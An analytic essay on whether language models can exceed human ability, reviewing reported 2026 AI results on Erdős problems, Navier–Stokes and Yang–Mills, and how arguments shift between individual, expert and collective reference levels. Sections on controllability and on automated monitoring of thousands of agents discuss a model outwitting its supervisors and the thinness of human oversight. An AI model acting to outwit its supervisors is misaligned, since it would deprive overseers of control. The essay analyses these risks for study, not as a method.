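Mathematics provides the clearest tests of discovery because mathematicians keep lists of unsolved problems and can check answers. But a problem listed as unsolved may already have been solved. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems, questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (SiliconANGLE, 2026). GPT-5 had instead found solutions in published papers that the main website for these problems had not yet recorded.

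A company can also report its successes and leave out its failures. In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten results by Astra, including the one on non-sofic groups. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that an OpenAI researcher admitted to failures on other major problems, but that the company hasn't said how many. Readers therefore can't tell whether the ten successes came from 12 attempts or 1,000.

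Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test that avoids both problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, chose 68 of its 652 unsolved problems for their difficulty and interest. Any solution had to merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human produced it. Erdős died in 1996, so mathematicians had already spent at least thirty years with the chance to solve them. Nobody had done so by the day the test began, so people's pooled score was zero, compared with 100% by definition on Humanity's Last Exam.

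A system has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It works alone, without internet access, but with mathematical software and 476,000 papers dated up to 2022. It gets one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. Four of the five models tested solved no problems. Astra's 3% came from solving two problems, which cost $218 and $247.

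Epoch AI then made further attempts with larger budgets and different software, and Astra solved three more:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 is about sets of whole numbers in which no two groups of members have the same sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} is an example, and so is {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest member of such a set with n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. A disproof means that no fixed fraction works.

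Every success on the three additional problems cost more than $300, so the 3% partly reflects the budget. But a larger budget didn't help with the remaining problems, which Epoch AI attempted 172 times without solving any. Its attempts at all the problems cost over $220,000 in total. The 3% may also understate ability because proofs had to be in Lean. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem earlier in the year, its proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. The Lean version was that long mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the 18-page version could cite.

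On the benchmark's web page, Adamczewski and Bloom record that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October, many of them in a large release of proofs by OpenAI. Their count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, so it doesn't measure AI performance.

Astra's five solutions are good evidence against a cap at pooled knowledge. Nobody knew the answers, people contributed only the problems and the published literature, and Lean checked the proofs. The remaining doubt is whether the Lean statements match the original problems. Of the 68 statements, 50 came from Google DeepMind's library of conjectures, and AI systems translated the other 18, which Bloom later reviewed.

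### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law of motion to fluids. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each, asks whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time under these equations, which mathematicians call a blow-up. OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, that a blow-up can happen. In its solution, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and creates a vortex that gets thinner and faster until its speed has no limit.

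Much of the method came from people. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) traces it to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They build an infinite series of layers, each a well-behaved solution, and combine them into a solution that blows up. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the combined force can be too irregular to meet the prize problem's terms. AI appears to have added a way of combining the layers that keeps the force smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

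OpenAI's staff also steered the search. They gave groups of AI agents different versions of the question, some aimed at a proof and others at a disproof. When one group solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents from other Millennium problems to this one and showed them that solution. They used another AI tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The successful group had about 10,000 agents, which could read a stored copy of the internet. It found the proof about 88 hours after the effort began, and Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean.

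The proof's origins are disputed. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been using AI models, including OpenAI's, on closely related problems, and Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI had benefited from that work. *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the company denied all the allegations. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was published, but concedes that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products may have helped improve its models. Either way, the pair didn't have this result. They had solved the problem for a fluid without viscosity and had an unverified proof for an easier version of Navier–Stokes.

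Lean accepted the code, but this doesn't confirm that OpenAI's written proof is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the two and found that they don't match. In one lemma, for example, the written proof claims a stronger estimate than the code proves. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen still thinks the code contains a solution to the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

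The mismatch matters a great deal to mathematicians who want to learn from the paper, but much less for a claim about a cap. If the code proves the right statement, an AI system has reached a result that no human had, even if the paper contains errors.

### The October manuscripts and later claims

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the unreleased model behind the Navier–Stokes result. *Napokon računalo koje*, on the Croatian site Monitor.hr, reports that they cover 372 open problems, that OpenAI prepared the release with independent experts, and that an average result took about three hours of reasoning. Many of the manuscripts have Lean proofs, and OpenAI acknowledges that the others could contain errors. Open problems also vary widely in difficulty, and some Erdős problems have stayed open only because hardly anyone had tried them. The solutions to problems on Bloom's list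 are therefore stronger evidence than the total, because he chose those problems for their difficulty before anyone knew which ones would be solved.

Later in October, OpenAI claimed that its model had solved half of another Millennium problem by proving that Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. The other half, called the mass gap, asks for a proof that the theory predicts no massless particles. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists whom OpenAI had asked to assess the proof said on 10 November that they were satisfied. They had checked that the statement in the Lean code, which runs to about a million lines, was the right one. They didn't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not published.

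This proof also builds on a person's work. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, says the proof extends a very complicated programme that Tadeusz Balaban began in the 1980s. Witten believes ten people like Balaban would have finished the programme by the 1990s.

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster* (2026), Alpöge chose the approach and steered towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, after which Claude "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. He admits that he isn't yet expert in Claude's parts of the argument. The same day, he and Buckmaster claimed a blow-up for Navier–Stokes with no outside force, which would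 go further than OpenAI's result.

Reports differ on how much of this outsiders have checked. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* says specialists in computer-checked mathematics have certified the Riemann proof. The newspaper's other article says nobody outside the team has reported confirming that the Lean statement is really the Riemann hypothesis. It also quotes the Oxford mathematician James Maynard as 98 or 99% certain the proof is correct. Both articles say the new Navier–Stokes claim still lacks an outside check, and part of the evidence for it was unpublished. The Riemann proof is probably right, but the earlier results are safer examples for now.

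### Establishing a discovery in biology

Biologists have no equivalent of the proof checker Lean, and it can be much harder in biology than in mathematics to establish who discovered something. For example, a company might announce that its model helped discover a new enzyme system, and a laboratory might reply that it had already studied the system for years and had shared its findings with the model.

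If the laboratory already had the essential result, the model didn't go beyond what people knew, even if nothing about the system had been published. If the model added something the laboratory had missed, that part might still be a discovery. To settle this, someone would have to compare dated records of what the researchers knew, what they told the model and what it answered. This difficulty affects open problems in mathematics less, because a mathematician with a full solution usually has strong reasons to publish it. But the dispute over Buckmaster and Alpöge's work shows that unpublished ideas can complicate claims of discovery there too.

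### Models with a historical cut-off

All these results come from systems that had reinforcement learning or other later training, so they don't show what prediction alone can do. A cleaner test would be whether a base model trained only on text up to a particular year can reach discoveries that people made afterwards.

Developers could test for this cap by training a model only on text from before 1905, the year Einstein published special relativity. By then physicists had failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the substance they thought carried light, and Hendrik Lorentz had published equations close to the ones Einstein needed. If the model could derive the rest of the theory, learning to predict text would have enabled it to go beyond everything people had written at the time. We already know that the theory is correct and important, whereas finding that out about a new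 idea can take decades.

The test would have to avoid revealing the answer. If researchers asked the model what follows when every observer measures the same speed of light, they would be supplying half of Einstein's idea. It would be fairer to give the model the puzzling experiments and ask for an explanation. A less demanding test suits a base model better. Researchers could collect 100 findings made after the model's training data ends, write a false alternative to each in the same style, and see which version the model finds more probable. A model that guessed would get about 50 right, give or take 5, so a score of 70 would be very unlikely to be luck.

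Even 70 might not be beyond human ability, because well-informed scientists of the period could have guessed many of the findings too, and nobody can go back and test them. Predictions that scientists published at the time might partly substitute for that test. Later knowledge could also leak in, since a scanned book from 1890 may have a modern introduction, and a single misdated physics text could spoil the result.

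A failure would be hard to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1905 than developers use today, and the model might have had too little to learn from. The researchers would need to show that it was otherwise competent, for example by testing it on physics that was already in the textbooks. Success would be much more informative, because it would refute the claim that a model trained to predict text can't go beyond what the people who wrote its training text had found.

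FrontierMath Erdős already works like this for recent models. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the training data of every model they evaluated ended by June 2026, before anyone had solved any of the 68 problems. But these models are finished systems, so a success can't be credited to prediction alone.

### One new result and years of organised work

A single checked proof is enough to refute the claim that AI systems can't go beyond what people already know, but it doesn't show that a system can match what people achieve together over years. In Ngo's terms, that would mean beating a large group of n people over a long time t, and none of the results above comes from such a contest.

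The Navier–Stokes comparison depends on when we start counting the time. Mathematicians had known about the problem since 1934 and hadn't solved it, while OpenAI's agents took less than four days. But the agents started from everything those mathematicians had published, including a method that had overcome much of the difficulty. If all 10,000 agents had run for the full 88 hours, they would have worked 880,000 hours, or about 440 working years at 2,000 hours a year. Nobody has organised hundreds of experts to spend a year on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach. Such a group might have found the missing step.

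Witten makes the same point with his remark about ten Balabans. He thinks people could have proved the Yang–Mills result decades ago, but too few worked on it. If he's right, the AI system exceeded what humanity had done but not what it could have done. A defender of a collective cap can always argue that people could have done the same with more time, but then has to specify how many people and how much time. Otherwise no proof could count against the cap, because people could eventually have found any proof.

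Comparing AI systems with mathematicians who don't use them is also becoming difficult. Buckmaster and Alpöge used AI models in their own work, and other mathematicians increasingly do the same. A fair comparison would need a group of mathematicians who agreed to work without AI for years, on problems that AI systems hadn't already solved.

Besides writing proofs, mathematicians collectively decide which questions are worth asking, invent the concepts that later proofs rely on, and explain results so that others can build on them. At a Royal Society meeting in October, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that AI companies were doing only one part of the job, according to Hindustan Times. A million lines of code that nobody fully understands may settle a question but give mathematicians little to use on the next one.

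The mass gap could show how far AI systems depend on an existing human programme. Witten guesses that a proof is "pretty far off", because nobody has done for the mass gap what Balaban did for the first part of the problem. If an AI system proved it soon without such a programme, it would have had to find the approach as well as the missing steps, work that has so far taken mathematicians years.

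## Checking whether an argument changes its reference level

Anyone who takes Witten's remark about ten Balabans to mean "humans could have done it" has switched from the mathematicians who left the problem open to a larger, imagined group that might have solved it. That comparison may be worth making too, but a listener can easily miss the switch because "humans" describes both groups.

### Five blanks

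Switches are easier to spot once someone has written the claim out in full:

> [System] cannot do better than [humans] at [task], given [resources on each side], because [cause].

With the blanks filled in, Zhang and colleagues' Proposition 1 is roughly that a perfect predictor, sampled at its original temperature, cannot do better than the best source in its training data, because it repeats the sources' answers in proportion to how often they appear. This applies to questions that every source is equally likely to have answered, with one answer allowed per question. A reader can check each part of that claim. "A language model cannot surpass humans" omits the task, the resources and the cause, and is vague about which model and which humans it means.

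The next step is to fill in the blanks separately for each premise and for the conclusion, then compare the entries. A difference doesn't always ruin the argument. On a single task, with the same resources, human scores normally come in this order:

typical person ≤ best expert ≤ well-organised group that includes the expert

A model that can't beat the typical person can't beat the expert or the group either, so a cap at one level implies a cap at every higher level. It follows that a win at one level refutes the caps at every lower level. Neither inference works in reverse, because a model can beat the typical person and still be unable to beat the expert or the group.

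The order holds only if the task stays the same. A chess program can beat every grandmaster and still be worse than a child at almost everything else. A vote has no fixed place in the order either, because ten mediocre judges can outvote a good one.

A separate check is whether the proposed cause would produce a limit at this level rather than another. For example, if a model's limit comes from the text it learned from, it is hard to see why the limit would fall at one person's ability, since no single person wrote all of that text.

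### "It learned only from humans, so it will stay controllable"

Filling in the blanks for this argument gives two very different columns:

| Blank | "It learned only from humans" | "It will stay controllable" |
|---|---|---|
| System | One model | Everything the developer runs, including copies and tools |
| Task | Writing the kinds of things people write | Getting round the people in charge |
| Humans | Everyone who contributed text | The few people supervising it |
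| Resources | Not stated | Not stated |
| Cause | The text contains only human work | Not stated |

The premise supports at most a cap at the collective level, but the conclusion requires a cap at the individual level, because the supervisors are only a few people. A system that knew everything that con artists, hackers and generals have written down would satisfy the premise and could still outwit its supervisors.

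Formal research on safe imitation avoids this gap by specifying one person to imitate. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that learns from a single demonstrator and can ask that person what to do. It deliberately underestimates the probability of each action and uses the leftover probability to ask. If it assigns probability 0.7 to the demonstrator turning left and 0.3 to turning right, it might turn left with probability 0.6, turn right with probability 0.25 and ask with probability 0.15. It asks less and less often as it learns. The paper proves that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout, its probability stays limited when the imitator acts instead.

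Here the premise and the conclusion are about the same person. The guarantee depends on what that person would do, not how clever they are, so it would be worth little if the demonstrator were reckless. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) similarly expects an imitator to act mostly as its human mentor would. It proposes a different kind of agent because an imitator is unlikely to do much better than its mentor, which is a drawback if the mentor isn't very good at the task.

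A language model trained on the internet has no such demonstrator. *Conditioning Predictive Models* says imitation is safe because it produces only what safe humans would produce, so somebody has to choose those humans. Choosing them for safety alone may not be enough to make the system useful. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* points out that imitation needs examples from experts on the task, whereas people without that expertise can often give feedback. A perfect imitator of those experts would be as good at the task as they are, and might be much better at it than its supervisor.

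People sometimes control others who are more skilled than they are. A hospital manager can oversee surgeons without being able to operate, partly because other surgeons can judge their work. Someone defending the conclusion could similarly argue that humanity as a whole can keep control of a system that no individual could. But they would also have to show that the right people would notice a problem and act together in time, and training a system on human text doesn't guarantee that.

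### "It beats experts in many fields, so there is no cap"

The evidence in this argument compares a model with individual experts, but the conclusion compares it with humanity as a whole. Adding more fields doesn't fix this mismatch. A model that beats the best cryptographer, the best lawyer and the best chess player at their own subjects has beaten three individual experts. Humanity has all three and many more, and they can work together.

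An argument may also change the task. A claim about "many fields" often covers only short exam questions in those fields, while a claim of "no cap" covers research, management and everything else people do.

*When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?*, an essay about Zhang and colleagues' chess paper, criticizes people who conclude from a model's success at one task that machines are beginning to think. But the essay also overreaches, in the opposite direction, when it reports that Zhang and colleagues concluded that transcendence is evidence against general intelligence. They said only that they had no evidence of superhuman solutions. A study of chess models that never played much above a 1500 rating provides little evidence either way about what larger models can discover.

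Astra's solutions to the Erdős problems would be better evidence for "no cap", but even they refute only a cap at the level of people's pooled knowledge. The "no cap" claim also rules out a cap at the level of what people can achieve through organised work.

### A forecast that contains three claims

A participant in an online discussion predicted that language models would level off at a roughly human ability to think. Their knowledge would be broader than any human's, their intelligence "not far above" ours and their creativity "maybe below". The participant added that events might soon prove this wrong, which is fair, but no single event could settle all of it:

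| Claim | Humans it seems to mean | A test |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge broader than a human's | One person | An exam in a hundred subjects |
| Intelligence "not far above" | Not stated | Unfamiliar problems, with a human baseline and a margin fixed beforehand |
| Creativity "maybe below" | Not stated | Unsolved problems, or new concepts that a model has to invent |

The claim about knowledge was correct. It also means that the individual human level does not cap a language model's breadth, so nobody can use the forecast to defend such a cap.

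The claim about intelligence depends on what counts as "far". One reader could call Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-2 far above the average person's, another could call it slightly above, and a third could point out that it is below the human testers' pooled score. The forecast is compatible with all three readings, so the score can't test it until someone specifies which humans to compare the model with and how large the margin must be.

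The participant contrasted creativity with AI companies' promises that their next models would solve unsolved problems. If that is the standard, "below" means below humanity as a whole, because most people never solve an open problem. Finished systems have since met this standard in mathematics. But the participant's reason was that real insight requires rebuilding concepts from simpler parts, and a proof built from existing techniques might not require such rebuilding. A model trained only on text from before 1905 would test that reason better. The claim also can't be tested while it includes "maybe", because "maybe below" is compatible with both a creative model and an uncreative one.

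All three claims rest on the same cause, that a language model predicts what a human would say, but the reference level changes partway through the argument. A model that predicted only one person would know about as much as that person, so a language model's superhuman breadth of knowledge has to come from predicting many people. The limit on intelligence, however, seems to come from predicting one. If a model can combine many people's knowledge, the participant needs to explain why it can't also combine their reasoning.

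Someone replied with Yudkowsky's argument that prediction can take more intelligence than writing. The participant accepted this but doubted that a predictor of humans could ever predict a superintelligence. Similarly, the participant thought a model could probably predict the language of aliens only if the aliens thought much as we do. Another reader guessed that a model would predict the aliens badly, but still better than gzip, a program that compresses files by finding repeated strings. The comparison with aliens changes the reference level once more. If a model can produce only what some human could write, its limit is any conceivable human, as in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, rather than the roughly human level of the original forecast.

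### When a sceptic's claim moves up a level

Suppose a sceptic says that a language model can't match a specialist because it only imitates specialists. When models outscore people with doctorates on questions in the subjects those people studied, the sceptic says instead that models can't discover anything. After a model proves something new, the sceptic says that enough mathematicians could have proved it too.

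Each of these claims is reasonable, and the last one may well be true. People should also change their claims when the evidence changes. But it is misleading for a sceptic to present all three as one position that has never been wrong.

A sceptic who openly narrows a claim admits that the earlier version was wrong and gives up any conclusions that depended on it. For instance, a sceptic who said a profession was safe because models lack expert depth can't keep that advice after switching to the claim that models make no discoveries, since most professionals don't make any either. An honest revision also includes a test that could refute the new claim, specified before the next result arrives.

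A sceptic who moves the cap from the expert to the collective also needs a new explanation for it. If imitating specialists was supposed to keep models below the specialist, a clear win over specialists counts against that explanation, and the sceptic can't simply reuse it for the collective. Suppose the sceptic starts with a 40% probability of a cap at the expert, 30% of a cap at the collective and 30% of no cap at either. The win rules out the cap at the expert. If the win was equally likely under the other two possibilities, each now has a probability of 50%, so the sceptic's confidence in some human cap should fall from 70% to 50%. Moving the whole 40% to the collective ignores this evidence and leaves that confidence at 70%.

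Ngo handles a change of reference level well in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*. He predicted that by the end of 2025 neural networks would beat any human at writing effective multi-step plans. The prediction proved controversial, so he explained that he meant one person's performance across many domains, not the best human in each. For example, a model's business plans might be better on average across all the companies that the consultancy McKinsey advises than any single person's. This lowers the standard from the expert to the individual, but he announced it well before the deadline, so readers could still judge the prediction by the clarified standard.

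### What each cap would limit

If a cap held models at the level of one competent person, they could do a great deal of office work, but they couldn't diagnose a rare disease as well as a specialist or find a subtle flaw in a good encryption scheme. A specialist could see through any plan they devised. A cap at the expert level would let a model do any single job as well as the best person in it. Specialists could still follow and check each piece of its work, though work that drew on six fields might require six specialists.

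A cap at pooled knowledge would do little to prevent misuse. A model under this cap might not invent a new weapon, but it could explain every known one to somebody who had never studied the subject. It couldn't find new software flaws, but it could describe every flaw that anyone had already found, including some still unrepaired.

Organised work includes what companies, laboratories and armies do, so a system capped at that level could still run a company better than its competitors or win a war against a small country. The cap would mean only that enough people, working together for long enough, could match the system.

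### How copies and speed get round a cap

These limits all concern how good a system's work is, which is only one of the ways a system can outdo people. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes three, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that interact. Adding more of them, or organising them better, improves it.
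- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice can't do at all, much as humans can do things that other animals can't.

Bostrom compares speed superintelligence with a typical human mind. He compares collective superintelligence with the groups that exist today, as a comment titled *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important* points out. Humanity as a whole already far exceeds any one person, but Bostrom doesn't call it superintelligent on that basis. So even when using the word "superintelligence", a writer needs to specify which humans are the comparison.

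A cap at the expert would rule out superhuman quality within a field, but not superhuman speed or numbers. Suppose a model is exactly as good as the best specialist in every field. A human team can include the best cryptographer only once, but a developer can run a thousand copies of the model, all equally good. If a problem also needs a number theorist and a chip designer, the developer can assign copies to those jobs. Copies don't need to sleep, and if each thinks ten times as fast as a person, it can do a year's thinking in about five weeks. On a problem that they could divide well, such a group could beat any human team.

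This is consistent with the rule that a cap at one level implies a cap at every higher level. The rule applies only when the system and its resources stay the same, and here the system has changed from one copy to a thousand.

Making one person faster has a different effect from adding more people. The reading-group guide gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. Someone who works ten times as fast finds it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching separately find it only a little sooner than one would. Adding people helps most when they can split up the work, while speed also helps when each step depends on the one before.

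Developers already run models in very large numbers. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that, by Anthropic's figures, about 30,000 agents at a time were doing research and engineering on the company's most-used internal platform in August 2026. Running all 168 hours of the week, 30,000 agents would work as many hours as 126,000 people on 40-hour weeks. If every agent were as good as the best expert in its field, they would form a larger group of top experts than any human organisation has ever had.

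Anthropic said that Claude was not yet working fully autonomously in any area of research and development it had measured. But a smaller experiment suggests what a group of agents can do. Anthropic gave nine agents an open-ended problem in AI safety research and let them share their findings on a common forum. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, they closed 97% of the gap in performance that the task measured, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of computing. Two people working full time for a week put in about 80 hours, so the agents had roughly ten times as long, though this averages less than four days per agent. Anthropic ran the comparison on its own model and on only one problem.

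### Why 30,000 copies are worth less than 30,000 experts

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which limits how much they gain from checking each other. Suppose n copies each estimate a number, their errors are equally large on average, and the correlation between any two copies' errors is ρ. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they are identical. Averaging the estimates is then as accurate as averaging this many independent ones:

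n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the errors of 30,000 copies have a correlation of 0.1, their combined estimate is about as accurate as one from 10 independent estimators. At a correlation of 0.5, that number falls to about 2. This limit applies to combining estimates, not to dividing labour, so 30,000 copies can still write 30,000 different pieces of a program. But if they all misunderstand what the program is for, adding more copies won't reveal the mistake.

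A group whose members think alike can also give up on good ideas too early. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) gives the example of stomach ulcers. Early evidence favoured excess acid as the cause, and most researchers stopped looking for bacteria, but a few dissenters kept looking and eventually showed that bacteria were responsible. If everyone had weighed the evidence in the same way, the community might have dropped the bacterial explanation completely.

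Singer and Garzino Demo think that working in groups has fewer drawbacks for AI agents than for people, and they want developers to build teams of agents that approach problems differently. They don't conclude that groups of AI systems will fail. Their evidence comes mainly from human groups and mathematical models, and they expect it to apply to AI agents because it depends on the structure of hard problems. If they're right, using several different models would remove some of the weakness that copies of one model share.

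Coordination also has drawbacks. One participant in the discussion of Bostrom's chapter estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and blamed the scientific community's limited capacity to notice and absorb new work. Another replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. For example, many laboratories could do the first experiments on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, but a few years later a publishable experiment required stacking sheets of different materials almost perfectly. Copies that can share what they remember might avoid the limit on absorbing new work, but they would still find the remaining problems harder.

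Some of the work also can't go faster just because there are more agents. Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, gives the overall gain when a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If 90% of a project becomes 12 times as fast, the whole project becomes only 5.7 times as fast, and adding more copies can never make it more than 10 times as fast. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

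METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found a similar gap between individual and overall gains when it spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the company's most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, while the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as a year earlier. If the 12-fold figure were accurate, speeding up about 55% of the work by that much would double the overall pace, under Amdahl's law. But METR considered the staff's answers very weak evidence and put the true overall figure anywhere between 1.3 and 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Outsiders can't properly check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according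 to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

More copies of a model can't always make up for a missing ability. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, METR found AI still unable to make the most important contributions to training models by itself. If copies can't take a necessary step alone or together, 30,000 of them will all get stuck there.

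So a group of models capped at expert level could be superhuman, but wouldn't necessarily be. The volume of their work alone would still make the cap less reassuring. Mint reports that an automated monitor checks every action of Anthropic's agents before they carry it out, and that it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions in August. A separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those cases reach a person. Even if each agent were no cleverer than the person reviewing its work, people would see only a tiny part of what the agents do.

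The caps in this table apply to a single copy of a system:

| Cap at | What would refute it | What safety it would offer |
|---|---|---|
| The individual | Correct answers across more subjects than any one person can master | A supervisor could understand any one piece of its work, but not keep watch over thousands of copies |
| The expert | A win over a field's best specialists on new questions, with the resources on both sides stated | Specialists could check its work, but a large group of copies might still outdo any human team |
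| The collective: aggregated judgement | More accurate answers than the vote or average of a large group | Very little, since a single expert can sometimes beat a vote |
| The collective: pooled knowledge | A checked result that nobody had, even if it only combines what two people knew | It could not invent new dangers, but could help anyone use the known ones |
| The collective: organised work | A win over a large, well-funded group of people who work for years without AI | Humanity could match it by organising in time, but one company or country might not |
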